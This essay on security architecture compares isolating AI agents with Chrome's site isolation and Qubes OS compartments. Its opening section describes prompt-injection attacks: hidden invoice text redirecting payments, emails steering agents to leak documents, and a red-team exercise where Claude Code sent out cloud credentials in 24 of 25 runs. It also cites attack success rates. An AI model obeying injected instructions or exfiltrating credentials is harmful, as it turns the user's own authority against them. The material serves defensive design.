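# How isolating AI agents differs from isolating websites and desktop applications

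## What isolation can cost and why agents reopen the question

In computer security, isolation is a limit on what a program can read, change or contact. Something outside the program enforces it, usually the operating system or the browser. Engineers have used isolation for decades to keep a fault or an attack from spreading to the rest of a machine, and they now apply it to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), email or a payment service. Several companies offer agents that work inside people's own accounts, where a misled agent can do serious damage. Isolation limits that damage, but it takes extra memory and computing time and prevents users from completing some tasks. People who build and study agents disagree about which of these drawbacks will matter more.

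### Agents, authority and prompt injection

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, called the runtime, keeps a list of messages that begins with standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the list and either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the runtime makes it, adds the result to the list and gives the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the runtime reaches its limit on steps. The list therefore contains tool output as well as the user's request, such as the text of an email along with the instruction to open it.

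An agent's authority is what it can do with the accounts, credentials and tools it holds, so the same model can have almost no authority in one product and a great deal in another. Pirch and colleagues studied agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. These agents need account credentials, local files and access keys for outside services to do much. Commercial products ask for similar access. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that works across the apps a person uses every day, with each person deciding how much access it gets. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love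 to have an agent read his email and pay his bills, but he doesn't trust any of the current ones to do it.

Suppose someone less cautious has an assistant that can read all their mail and make payments from their bank account. Each Friday the owner asks it to pay the week's bills. The assistant has to open messages from strangers, because many bills come from them. One message looks like an ordinary invoice, but it also contains a line in invisible characters, saying that the supplier has changed banks and the assistant should send the balance to a new account today. If the model treats that line as part of its instructions, the money goes to a thief.

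This is a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and treats as instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives the hypothetical case of an email that gets an agent to forward its user's tax documents to an attacker. The technology news site The Decoder reported that an automated attacker OpenAI built for its own security tests devised an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. In October 2026 the email-security company Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign that included prompt injection aimed at email agents, a case close to the Friday example.

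The bank in that example receives a valid request from an assistant that the owner has authorized, so the thief doesn't need to break any software or learn a password. The attack is possible because language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its attacks on several browsers with built-in agents, treats this as a fundamental limitation.

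Attackers often fail, but their success rate depends on the model and on how persistent they are. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covered 19 models, 19.6% of injection attempts succeeded on average when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a rule-based check did. Newer models can do much better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time on a different benchmark, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. Anyone can keep sending emails to a mailbox, so the second figure is probably more relevant to the Friday assistant. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of cooperating agents to search for injections that work, and concluded that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to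 the strongest of these attackers.

### What isolation does

One response is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of the requests they saw and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Isolation limits what an agent can do regardless of what the model treats as its instructions or whether anyone is watching.

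In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also asked it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the agent's own user, little about it would have seemed suspicious to the model. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing message.

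Isolation runs programs in separate compartments. A compartment may be a process (a running program with its own memory), a container (which gives a group of processes a restricted view of files and network), or a virtual machine (which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system). These differ in strength, but the boundary also has to be in the right place. For example, Meta (2026) describes Muse as running in a virtual machine that also holds the person's data. That boundary can keep other people's agents out, but it does not by itself separate the agent from the data.

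The same goes for the Friday assistant. Running the whole assistant in a virtual machine would protect the files on its owner's laptop, but the false invoice would still work, because the mailbox and the payment service would both be inside. A different design puts the part that reads mail in one compartment and the part that pays in another, so the thief's text can reach only a model that cannot pay. But the paying part still needs an amount and an account number from the mail. Honest and false invoices both depend on this cross-boundary flow, meaning data that an agent reads in one compartment and uses or sends in another.

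### Two prices

Isolation uses memory and processor time and adds delay, in amounts that depend on the kind of compartment. Anthropic compares three of its products on this point. Its chat service has to start a container before it can run code, Claude Code uses a sandbox built into the user's operating system that adds little delay, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, was designed to boot a full virtual machine. The developer also has to do the work of building the isolation.

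Lost function is the set of tasks that isolation makes impossible, unreliable or too laborious. For example, the container in Anthropic's chat service keeps no workspace between sessions and cannot see the user's files. Anthropic says its "blast radius is minimal, but so is the ceiling", meaning that a failure inside it can do very little harm but the agent can also do less for the user. Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's tools in a separate browser where the user is not logged in to anything, which stops a malicious page from using the agent to take data from the user's accounts. It acknowledges that this also removes much of the convenience that made people want the agent. The user can log in again inside the separate browser, but this adds work every time.

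Products already differ in what they let agents read and do. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with agents. Firefox's agent is safer than ChatGPT Atlas's largely because it can do less. In Firefox's AI mode, the agent received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarize it, and it could not fill in forms. In Atlas's agent mode, the agent could read the page along with content embedded from other websites, and could type into forms. When the researchers asked it to do whatever a page instructed, it also followed the instructions they had placed there.

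Completely separating mail from payments would let the Friday assistant list the bills but not pay them. The owner would have to copy out the account numbers by hand, which is the chore they wanted to avoid.

The distinction matters because the two prices respond to different remedies. Better engineering and cheaper hardware can shrink compute cost, so a developer may reasonably adopt a slow design today and expect it to become tolerable. Neither one necessarily does anything for lost function. A computer ten times as fast would leave the Friday assistant exactly as unable to pay. The loss lasts until someone finds a safe way to give the function back. (The two do meet at the margin, since an agent so slow that its owner gives up on it has lost the function too.)

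Developers can sometimes keep a feature without giving up isolation. When browser developers moved the embedded parts of a page into separate processes, searching the page for a word became harder because its text was now split across those processes. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the developers had to rebuild the search so that it would work without leaking information between them. More recently, the payment company Stripe has let Muse make purchases without seeing the user's underlying payment details. The user approves the total in the chat, and for some shops Stripe then issues a virtual card that works only for that purchase.

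*APort Vault* (2026) gives some idea of how much function such an arrangement can preserve. It replayed 4,371 human-written attacks against 14 models that could transfer money. With the model alone, 140 of 76,842 trials ended in a transfer that the rules did not permit. When a separate program checked each transfer against fixed rules, this happened in none of 69,297 trials, and more than 25,000 payments still went through. One of the rules was an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions. In the Friday example, an allowlist would stop the payment to the thief. It would also cause a small loss of function, because it would block the first payment to a new plumber until the owner added the plumber to the list.

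### The readings in dispute

One view is that isolating agents will turn out like site isolation, in which a browser puts each website in its own process. Site isolation mainly required more memory and engineering work, and people went on using the web much as before. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, expects to extend the idea to agents. Chrome's design limits an agent to websites relevant to its current task, and separates those it may only read from those where it may also click and type. Trail of Bits wants to extend another browser protection to agents, the same-origin policy, which stops content from one web address from reading content from another. The firm says the extension needs further research, but expects the result to preserve the agent's power and convenience.

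On the desktop reading, isolating agents will have the same drawback as compartmentalized desktops such as Qubes OS, which divides one computer into many compartments and leaves its user to do by hand some things that an ordinary desktop does for them. A website seldom needs to see inside another website, but an agent is often useful because it works across several. Parker accepts this premise, giving the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. So do Lee, Keum and colleagues, who study how browsers with agents handle site isolation. *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, a post in the Qubes users' forum, starts from the claim that agents need deep access to a system to be useful, but it proposes splitting an agent across Qubes compartments.

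*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) also supports the desktop reading. The researchers simulated groups of agents under a scheme that labels sensitive data and passes the label to every agent the data reaches, so that a security policy can later block risky actions. Arranging the agents well reduced the share of tool calls that the labels touched, but could not bring it down to the level of an unrestricted system. The simulation used no live models and assumed that labels are never removed. The result is therefore best understood as a case for finding safe ways to remove labels, which is how the researchers use it.

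Both readings accept that agents need isolation and often have to cross the boundaries it creates. They disagree over whether developers can make those crossings safe without making them so narrow or tedious that the agent is no longer worth using. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that the most restrictive current designs severely limit an agent's usefulness, while the most permissive undermine decades of work on browser security.

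The answer may also vary by task, with neither precedent holding for agents in general. An agent that summarizes one public web page doesn't need access to anyone's account, so it can be strictly isolated with little downside beyond the extra compute. The Friday assistant, however, needs both untrusted mail and a bank account for the same task. Anthropic uses a different containment design for each of its three products, partly because their users differ in what they can be expected to judge for themselves. Pirch and colleagues also reach a mixed conclusion. They find that established operating-system defenses would deal with many of the weaknesses in current agents, but that some of the things agents do remain insecure by design.

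Judging which drawbacks isolation will have for a particular agent starts with what browsers and compartmentalized desktops each withheld. The next questions are what data and authority the agent's task needs, where to draw the boundary, and what harm permitted access could still cause. The remaining questions are how needed data can cross the boundary, how much the whole arrangement burdens daily use, and which historical lessons apply to agents.

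## How browsers isolated websites at a cost in memory and engineering

Browsers stopped websites from reading one another's content long before they put websites in separate processes. When Google introduced separate processes in Chrome in 2018, it more strongly enforced a rule that web developers already worked with, so most people noticed very little.

### The rule that came first

Under the same-origin policy, content from one origin cannot read content from another. An origin is a web address's scheme, host and port, so a bank's login pages and help pages have different origins if they sit on different hosts. web.dev's beginner guide *Same-origin policy* explains that browsers generally let a page embed content from another origin but not read it. A news page can show a photograph from another origin, or display a bank's page in a frame (a page inside another page), but the news page's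 scripts cannot read the photograph's data or the text in the frame.

For network traffic, *Same Origin Policy*, published by W3C, the web's main standards body, says that one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it. Sending can also do harm, because a malicious page can send a bank a request that looks like the user's own. Browsers can't ban sending, because links also send information, and under a ban every origin could link only to itself. W3C acknowledges that the rule on receiving also blocks some legitimate uses. The web therefore lost some functions to isolation, but this happened early, and developers built their sites around what remained.

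### What Spectre changed

In the late 2000s, browsers began to run web pages in renderer processes, which turn a page's code into what the user sees and have few rights on the machine. This protected the computer from malicious pages but did much less to protect websites from one another, because a page and the frames inside it usually shared a process even when they came from different sites. The code that enforced the same-origin policy between them ran in that process too, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could read another site's data. Chrome engineers Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov found 94 such flaws among the security bugs reported for Chrome from 2014 to 2018 (*Site Isolation*, 2019).

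Engineers can fix browser flaws one at a time, but Spectre, an attack that became public in January 2018, works even in a browser without flaws. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work has already changed which data are in the cache, the processor's fast memory. A script that times its own memory reads can detect the change and work out the contents of memory that the same-origin policy should keep it from reading. In the variants most practical for a web page, the script only has to run in the same process as the data.

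Browser makers also made the clocks available to scripts less precise and changed their JavaScript compilers to stop the processor from speculatively reading forbidden data. Reis and colleagues judged both measures inadequate. A script can build its own clock or amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock can detect it. The compiler changes could not keep up with new variants of the attack, and they slowed some workloads by up to 15%.

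Chrome's engineers assumed that a script can read everything in its own process, so they kept other sites' data out of that process. They had already been working towards this for years because of ordinary flaws, and Spectre made it urgent. The approach relies on the operating system and the hardware to stop attacks from one process on another.

### How Chrome separates sites

Chrome's Site Isolation locks each renderer process to a single site. When a user follows a link to a different site, Chrome replaces the process behind the tab. Site Isolation raised the share of navigations that cross a process boundary from 5.73% to 56%.

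Frames were the hardest part of isolating websites. Suppose a news page contains a frame from a bank. Chrome now runs the news page in one process and the bank's frame in another, and each process holds a placeholder for the part that runs in the other. Messages from the news page to the frame pass through the browser process, a privileged program that coordinates the others. A separate process combines the two painted areas into one picture, so neither site's code can read what the other has drawn.

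That still leaves a gap, because a page can request files from other sites. Chrome for Developers' *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92* gives the example of a malicious page that names a bank's balance file as the source of an image. The image would fail to display, but the balance would already be in the malicious page's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore withholds files from other sites before they reach the process if they appear to be HTML, XML or JSON, the formats that usually carry private data. It lets images, scripts and style sheets through because ordinary pages often load those from other sites.

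Finally, the browser process checks requests from renderers. An attacker who fully takes over a renderer can send forged messages, such as a request for the bank's cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in). The browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to, so it can refuse the request. It can also shut the renderer down, since a properly working renderer would never make such a request. According to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), the launch version addressed attacks like Spectre, and the defence against fully compromised renderers came later, on desktops with Chrome 77.

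Reports of flaws that let one origin read another's data fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched in 2018 to two in the six months after, and it also blocked those two. The counts are small, and researchers may have turned their attention elsewhere. They did begin to look for ways around the new boundary, such as tricking Chrome into putting two sites in one process.

### What it cost in memory, time and labour

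Reis and colleagues measured the overhead among real users for two weeks from October 1, 2018. They compared equal-sized groups running Chrome 69 on Windows, one with Site Isolation and one without. The data came from users who had left Chrome's usage reporting on.

| Measure | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, 50th percentile | 4.4 | 6.2 | +43.5% |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 | +50.6% |
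| Total browser memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB | +12.6% |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | +8.6% |
| Time to first content, all navigations, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2.25% |
| Time to first content, back and forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28.3% |
| Time to first content, back and forward, 99th percentile | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms | +6.8% |

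Running 50% more processes increased memory use by only 9–13% because the same work was divided among more of them. The median renderer process shrank from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB. Chrome also reuses a process when a user has the same site open in several places, which saves memory for people with many tabs.

The effect on page loading was small because Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network, and keeps a spare one ready. Going back or forward usually loads a page from the computer's own storage, so there is no network wait during which to start the process. The 28.3% increase for these loads amounts to a twentieth of a second. The two groups also loaded about the same number of pages, which is at least weak evidence that nothing people cared about had stopped working.

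A second test produced much worse figures. The researchers loaded eleven popular pages one at a time in an otherwise empty browser, five times each. Memory use generally rose with the number of processes, and the worst case was a gaming site that needed ten processes and used 89% more memory. Two other sites each needed five processes, but one used 5% more memory and the other 31% more, because the first already used so much memory that the extra processes made less difference.

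Both sets of figures are sound, but they measure different situations. The 89% is the overhead of isolation when one page has many small parts and nothing else is open to share with. Estimating the compute overhead of isolating an agent therefore depends on which situation its workload resembles. An agent that starts fresh compartments for every short task may be closer to the single page than to a person with a dozen tabs.

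Building site isolation into Chrome took five years and about 4,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from around 350 contributors, 20 of whom made 72% of the commits. Together they added or changed about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. The team released it in stages to limit the damage from mistakes. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 56 first separated web pages from browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads. Chrome 63 let companies isolate sites of their choice, and their reports identified at least 24 early problems. Chrome 67 then isolated every site on desktops.

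### Why pages lost so little

The same-origin policy already prevented a page from reading the contents of other origins, so moving sites into separate processes could disrupt only a short list of permitted interactions, such as sending a message to another window, focusing it or closing it. Pages mostly did not need an immediate response to these, so the browser process could relay them with a slight delay that would affect few sites.

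Pages on different subdomains of the same site could opt to access each other directly, and up to 13.4% of page loads used this feature. Putting every origin in a separate process would have broken it, so Chrome isolates whole sites instead, where a site is the scheme plus the registered domain. A company's login page and its public forum may therefore still share a process.

That choice weakens protection. In 2021, researchers exploited the weakness with an attack called Spook.js, as The Record's *New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature* reports. Chromium's overview page, *Site Isolation*, still describes isolating every origin as an experimental setting that will break some pages.

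The filter involved a similar compromise. Web servers often mislabel files, and many scripts arrive labeled as HTML. Chrome therefore also inspects the beginning of each file and blocks it only if the content matches the label. Trusting the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses and broken many sites. Inspection brought the figure below 1%, and pages could not detect most of the blocked responses. When the inspection is inconclusive, the filter allows the file, so some private data can get through.

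Engineers also had to change many browser features that assumed all of a page's frames sat in one process. For page search, the browser process now collects partial results from each renderer and combines them, and it must handle the case where a renderer has crashed. Printing, screen readers, spellcheck, drag and drop, and zoom also needed changes to keep working. Reis and colleagues list about thirty such features without claiming to be complete.

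Site Isolation changed a few things for web developers. For example, a page that resizes a frame and then sends it a message can no longer assume the frame has its new size when the message arrives. Reis and colleagues received around 20 reports of implementation bugs in the months after launch, but none was serious enough to make them turn Site Isolation off.

### Timers and shared memory

Isolation also let Chrome restore some features. In January 2018, browsers had made their clocks less precise and disabled SharedArrayBuffer, which lets several threads of a web application work on the same memory. One thread can count continuously in that memory while another reads the count, which makes a very precise clock. But the feature is valuable for heavy applications, and removing it disrupted some, such as AutoCAD. W3C TAG's *Document-Isolation-Policy* (2024) cites savings of about 40% in computation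 time. With Site Isolation in place, Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer on desktops in July 2018, went back to more precise timers and removed the compiler changes that had slowed JavaScript.

Chrome later put conditions on this gain. Chrome for Developers' *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions* explains that desktop pages could measure time in steps of 5 microseconds until Chrome 91, which limited pages on every platform to steps of 100 microseconds unless they opted in to a stricter mode. In 2021, Chrome 92 required the same opt-in for SharedArrayBuffer. Chrome made these changes because its filter let through images and scripts, which can occasionally contain private data, and because browser makers disliked having a web feature depend on how one browser arranged its processes.

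To opt in, a page had to promise to load nothing from another origin without that origin's consent. In practice, this cut the page off from other sites' pop-up windows and restricted the advertisements and other outside content it could embed. Only about 0.36% of page loads used SharedArrayBuffer, according to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Origin Trial*, but Zoom and Google Earth were among the sites at risk. Chrome offered a temporary exemption and later extended it to Chrome 124. In May 2025, *Document Isolation Policy* (Lamy, 2025) announced an easier route in Chrome 137 that does not affect pop-ups or embedded frames.

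So a few sites did lose functionality, though engineers eventually found a way to reduce the loss. Their pages needed a powerful capability and other people's content in the same process. Agents often need a similar combination.

### Phones

Google did not isolate every site on phones because doing so would have used too much memory. A phone browser usually has one active tab, and the operating system discards the others to save memory, so pages have fewer chances to share a process. In 2019, Chrome on Android began isolating sites, but only those where users enter passwords and only on phones with at least 2 GB of memory. These limits kept the increase in memory use to about 3–5%.

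Two years later, Google (2021) still found full isolation "too costly for most Android devices", but extended partial isolation to sites where people log in through another service, such as a Google account. As of Chrome 137, according to Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android*, Chrome on Android isolates a site by default once the user has logged in or submitted a form there. On phones with at least 4 GB of memory, it isolates all sites if the user turns on Advanced Protection, a setting for people at high risk, such as journalists.

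Seven years of engineering and better hardware had therefore not made the desktop design practical as a default on phones. Phone users could visit the same websites as desktop users, but with less protection. If isolating an agent takes too many resources, its developer may also be tempted to weaken the protection rather than remove a feature, because weaker protection is much harder for users to notice.

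### Extensions

Browser extensions, such as ad blockers and price comparison tools, fit the design less well. An extension can run a script inside the pages a user visits, in the page's own process. Those scripts used to be able to fetch data from every site the extension had permission to access, which was often every site on the web. Chromium's *Changes to Cross-Origin Requests in Chrome Extension Content Scripts* explains that a malicious page that took over its renderer could make the same requests and so reach data from all those sites.

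Chrome moved the wider access out of the page, so the extension's own process now fetches the data and passes it to the script. In Chromium's example, a script that needs an item's price should send only the item's number, and the extension should look up the price at a fixed address and return it. If the script could send any address, a malicious page could have the extension fetch the user's private data, defeating the purpose of the change.

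Less than 1% of extensions with more than 1,000 users needed rewriting (Anforowicz, 2019). Some must have been very popular, because at one point 14% of Chrome's users had an extension with the old access. Google worked with the developers and reduced that to 2% by October 2019. Chrome 87 ended the exemption in late 2020, and extensions that had not adapted by then risked breaking. Unlike ordinary pages, these extensions had relied on access that the new boundary cut off, so their developers had to redesign them or lose the feature.

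Agents are more like extensions than pages, but Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead* that ordinary extensions, unlike agents, seldom need continuous access to many sites. The remedy for extensions also relied on developers knowing in advance what their extensions would need to request. The developer of a price tool knows that it needs a price, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know what the next user will ask for. A fixed list of narrow requests would therefore either leave out many tasks or grow until it allowed almost anything.

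An agent with access to several origins also weakens the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several of the browsers they tested, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They are particularly wary of Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which runs as an extension and can insert code into pages. Parker warns that a compromised agent with no restrictions is effectively a way around Site Isolation. Chrome limits its own agent with Agent Origin Sets in response to that danger.

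### Why the cost stayed in compute

The most important condition for isolating sites was that almost no legitimate activity crossed the new boundary directly. The same-origin policy had restricted direct access between sites for years, so Chrome's engineers could separate them without deciding which useful combinations to forbid. Where pages did depend on direct access, the engineers could widen the compartment to include them all and accept the extra risk.

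Isolation was also easier because the remaining communication across the boundaries had fixed forms. The browser process can pass a message to the right window, or refuse a request for another site's cookies, without interpreting the content. The Friday assistant's payments are harder to check because a false invoice leads to the same form of request as a genuine one.

The other conditions were practical. Desktop computers had memory to spare, and most users had enough tabs open for processes to be shared. Google could fund five years of work and then deliver the result to everyone in an ordinary update. A company building an agent might meet those conditions, at least for a popular product. Whether anything useful has to cross the boundary depends on the agent's task.

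## How a compartmentalized desktop passed part of its cost to the user

Websites seldom need to access one another's data, but people constantly move things between desktop programs. They email a letter written in a word processor, or copy a figure from a bank's website into a spreadsheet. Ordinary desktops make this easy by giving most programs access to most of the user's files, so a malicious attachment can reach those files too. Qubes OS, a free operating system designed mainly for security, removes that shared access, so its users have to move things between compartments themselves.

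### Separate computers on one screen

Qubes OS divides a computer into virtual machines called qubes, each with its own files and windows. Someone might keep one for work, one for personal matters and one for banking. The project's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* estimates that a typical user needs around five, and that a high-profile target might use a dozen or more.

Xen, the program that creates and runs the virtual machines, runs directly on the hardware rather than on top of Windows or Linux. An attacker who takes over one qube would therefore have to defeat Xen to control the whole machine. A privileged compartment called dom0 shows every qube's windows on one desktop and gives each a colored border that programs inside a qube cannot forge, so the user can tell a banking window from an untrusted one. The network card and the USB controllers get qubes of their own, because outsiders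 can attack the code that handles these devices.

Qubes OS's *Security design goals* states that the system does not try to isolate programs in the same qube from one another, and that an attacker could compromise a buggy browser there as easily as on an ordinary Linux system. Users' protection therefore depends on what they put in the same qube.

### Deciding what belongs where

Qubes OS's *How to organize your qubes* says that nobody else can tell a user exactly how to divide up their activities, and it offers several fictional users as models. Carol, an investor, has a qube for each bank and investment firm but keeps all her credit cards in one, because thieves could do little with those accounts and she decided that separate qubes weren't worth the hassle. Alice, a programmer, separates her clients' code but sometimes combines building and testing, because running many qubes at once is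 cumbersome and takes a lot of memory.

Each Qubes user decides alone how much to separate, and the developers expect people to change their minds as they go. Chrome's engineers made a similar choice once for everybody when they isolated whole sites instead of every origin. A Qubes user who combines too much loses protection, but it is also possible to separate too much. For example, someone who does everything in disposables, which are qubes that delete themselves after use, can lose a document by forgetting to move it out first.

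### Sending one file

Suppose a user has a report in the work qube and wants to attach it to an email in the personal qube. The mail program cannot access the work qube's files, so the user has to copy the report to the personal qube first. The steps below follow Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files*.

| Step | Ordinary desktop | Qubes OS |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the file may go to the other compartment | No | Yes |
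| Find the file in the work qube's file manager | No | Yes |
| Choose the command that copies it to another qube | No | Yes |
| Name the destination in a dialog box | No | Yes |
| Click "attach" in the mail program | Yes | Yes |
| Find and select the file | Yes, in its usual folder | Yes, in a folder for incoming files |
| Send the message | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the leftover copy | No | Optional |

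That adds one decision and three actions, or four with the tidying. The actions are easy and probably take a practiced user a few seconds. They also improve security. The dialog box runs in dom0, so a program that has taken over the work qube cannot choose a destination without the user's knowledge.

The Qubes developers tell users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones, because a file from a less trusted qube might exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Sending the report follows this rule if the user trusts the work qube more. But if a friend sends back a corrected version, copying it into the work qube breaks the rule. The user can read the reply safely in a disposable qube, and Qubes can convert PDFs and images into sanitized copies, but continuing to edit the friend's version in the work qube is still risky.

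It isn't always obvious which qube is more trusted. John, a fictional teacher, does his online banking and email in his personal qube and edits documents in an offline work qube, partly in case a document is infected. If he copied a report from the work qube to the personal one, he might be putting an infected file in the qube where he does his banking.

Copying text takes less effort, though still more than usual. An ordinary copy and paste needs two keyboard shortcuts, and Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* describes four. The user copies the text, presses a second shortcut to put it on a clipboard that all qubes can use, presses a third in the destination window, and then pastes. Qubes empties the shared clipboard as soon as the third shortcut delivers the text. If every qube could read one clipboard all the time, copying a password from a password manager would expose it to all of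 them. The developers say the procedure becomes fast with practice, but users will always need the extra shortcuts to indicate which qube they mean.

Some organizations consider even this too permissive. SecureDrop makes a Qubes-based workstation for newsrooms that receive documents from anonymous sources. According to SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access*, copying between the workstation's qubes is off by default.

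Qubes automates a few crossings between qubes. A mail program can open every attachment in a disposable qube without asking the user. With a feature called Split GPG, a mail qube can have an offline qube sign a message with a secret key that the mail qube never holds. Developers could build these features because they knew in advance what one qube would request from another, as with the browser extension that only ever needs a price, but they could not have known that this user would want to send this report to a friend.

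### What became harder or unavailable

Graphics acceleration is the clearest loss. Games, video editors and many other programs rely on a graphics processor, or GPU, and Qubes OS does not let several qubes share one. Programs in a qube draw with the main processor instead, which is good enough for YouTube. In *Does QubesOS support paravirtualized 3d acceleration in Qubes (i.e. Virtio-GPU)?*, a thread on the project's forum, a user learned that this was the likely reason Firefox was slow. To get acceleration, a user has to dedicate a second GPU to one qube and accept that an attacker in that qube could exploit the GPU's flaws. The developers suggest using a separate device for such work.

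Qubes OS previously described not sharing a GPU between qubes as mostly a security decision, because sharing would make the code that displays windows much more complicated. That code currently adds only about 2,500 lines to dom0, where a flaw could expose every qube. The developers plan to add GPU sharing eventually, so this limitation may be temporary.

Devices take more work for a similar reason. Alice connects her webcam and microphone to the qube she is using for a call and disconnects them afterward, so she doesn't have to trust the call program's mute button. For external drives, the developers recommend connecting only the partition (a section of the drive) that the user needs, then making it available by hand inside the destination qube. Connecting the whole drive is simpler, but the destination qube would then have to interpret the drive's partition table, which a malicious drive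 could use to attack the qube.

New users also find that a program they installed is gone after a restart. A qube gets its system files from a template and cannot permanently change them, so the user has to install the program in the template and then restart the qube. The benefit is that several qubes can share one set of system files and one update. Programs written only for Windows need a Windows qube, which has long been less well integrated with the desktop than a Linux one.

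Some of this is improving. Qubes OS 4.3, released in December 2025, brought back Windows Tools, which connect a Windows qube to the rest of the system (Qubes OS, 2025). It can also start disposables before the user asks for them, much as Chrome keeps a spare process ready, and it has redesigned controls for connecting devices.

Qubes also needs more powerful hardware than an ordinary system, because it starts several virtual machines when the computer boots and reads from disk more slowly. The project recommends a fast processor, plenty of memory and a fast solid-state drive.

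### How many people use it

The project says it has tens of thousands of users. Its method, which it sets out in Qubes OS's *Statistics*, is to count the different internet addresses that contact its update servers each month. Users of Tor, a network that hides people's addresses, need a separate estimate:

Tor users = Tor requests × (other users ÷ other requests)

For example, if 30,000 ordinary addresses made 600,000 requests, or 20 each, then 100,000 requests through Tor would count as 5,000 more users. The formula assumes that people who use Tor request updates about as often as everyone else.

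The method can overcount or undercount. Two people behind one office connection count once, while a laptop that moves between home and a café may count twice. The count also leaves out anyone who has set their system to bypass the usual servers. Qubes OS's *Qubes counter* (2016) already warned that Tor distorted the figures. A post in *Whonix user base size*, a thread on the forum of a privacy system that comes with Qubes, put the number at nearly 25,000 some years ago. Such errors could make the estimate much too high or too low, but they are unlikely to hide millions of users.

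More than 2,100 people answered a Qubes OS survey in 2020. Of these, 54% had the system installed and 22% planned to install it. Many gave hardware compatibility as a reason for not using Qubes or for giving it up. The project did not publish percentages for the reasons, so the survey cannot show whether hardware problems or missing functions deterred more people. Respondents chose to take part, so people with some enthusiasm for Qubes are probably overrepresented. About 60% of respondents worked in IT.

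Even in this group, only about 21% named Qubes as the operating system they found most comfortable, against 48% for Linux. If all of that 21% had Qubes installed, they would still be only about two in five of the people who did. The rest presumably thought the protection was worth some discomfort.

The project ran another survey in 2026, open to people who had never installed Qubes. It closed on July 13, according to Qubes OS's *Last chance to take the 2026 user survey! (10-20 minutes)* (2026). The project does not appear to have published the results yet.

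### Did lost function keep it small?

In *GVT-g Discussion* (2019), a thread on the developers' mailing list, David Schissler wrote that he had tried Qubes and given up because of many small inconveniences. He said GPU acceleration for his local development work would probably be enough to bring him back. But he also said that he didn't really need that level of protection, and that he had gained more from buying newer laptops than from staying on older ones to use Qubes. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered.

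Participants in *Why hasn't "Qubes way" become standard?*, a thread on the Qubes forum, proposed several other reasons. Hardware is the best supported, because the 2020 survey also points to it. Qubes needs a powerful, compatible computer, and the developers say they have too few people to test and fix every combination of hardware. This poor compatibility comes mainly from a shortage of engineering, and it could have kept Qubes small even if the system had taken nothing away from its users.

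Participants disagreed more about how hard Qubes was to learn. One had used it for four years, still found nearly everything harder than on a normal computer, and often came close to giving it up. Another replied that even completely non-technical people can be productive if somebody helps them install and configure it. The two views are compatible, since most people don't have that help. Bob, the journalist among the project's fictional users, does well with a few simple rules because a colleague set up his laptop.

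One participant argued that smoother Windows support would give Qubes a much better chance with professionals, because many business programs exist only for Windows. This is the thread's strongest argument that lost function keeps people from using Qubes. The same participant pointed out that few employees can choose their operating system, which would limit Qubes at work however well it ran Windows programs. But that cannot explain why so few people use it at home. The more likely reason is that people who mostly browse, stream and send email don't feel much need for it, and increasingly do those things on phones.

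Like every system that people have to install themselves, Qubes is also at a disadvantage for that reason. A participant estimated that Linux as a whole runs on 3–5% of desktop computers, even though an ordinary Linux system is much less restrictive than Qubes.

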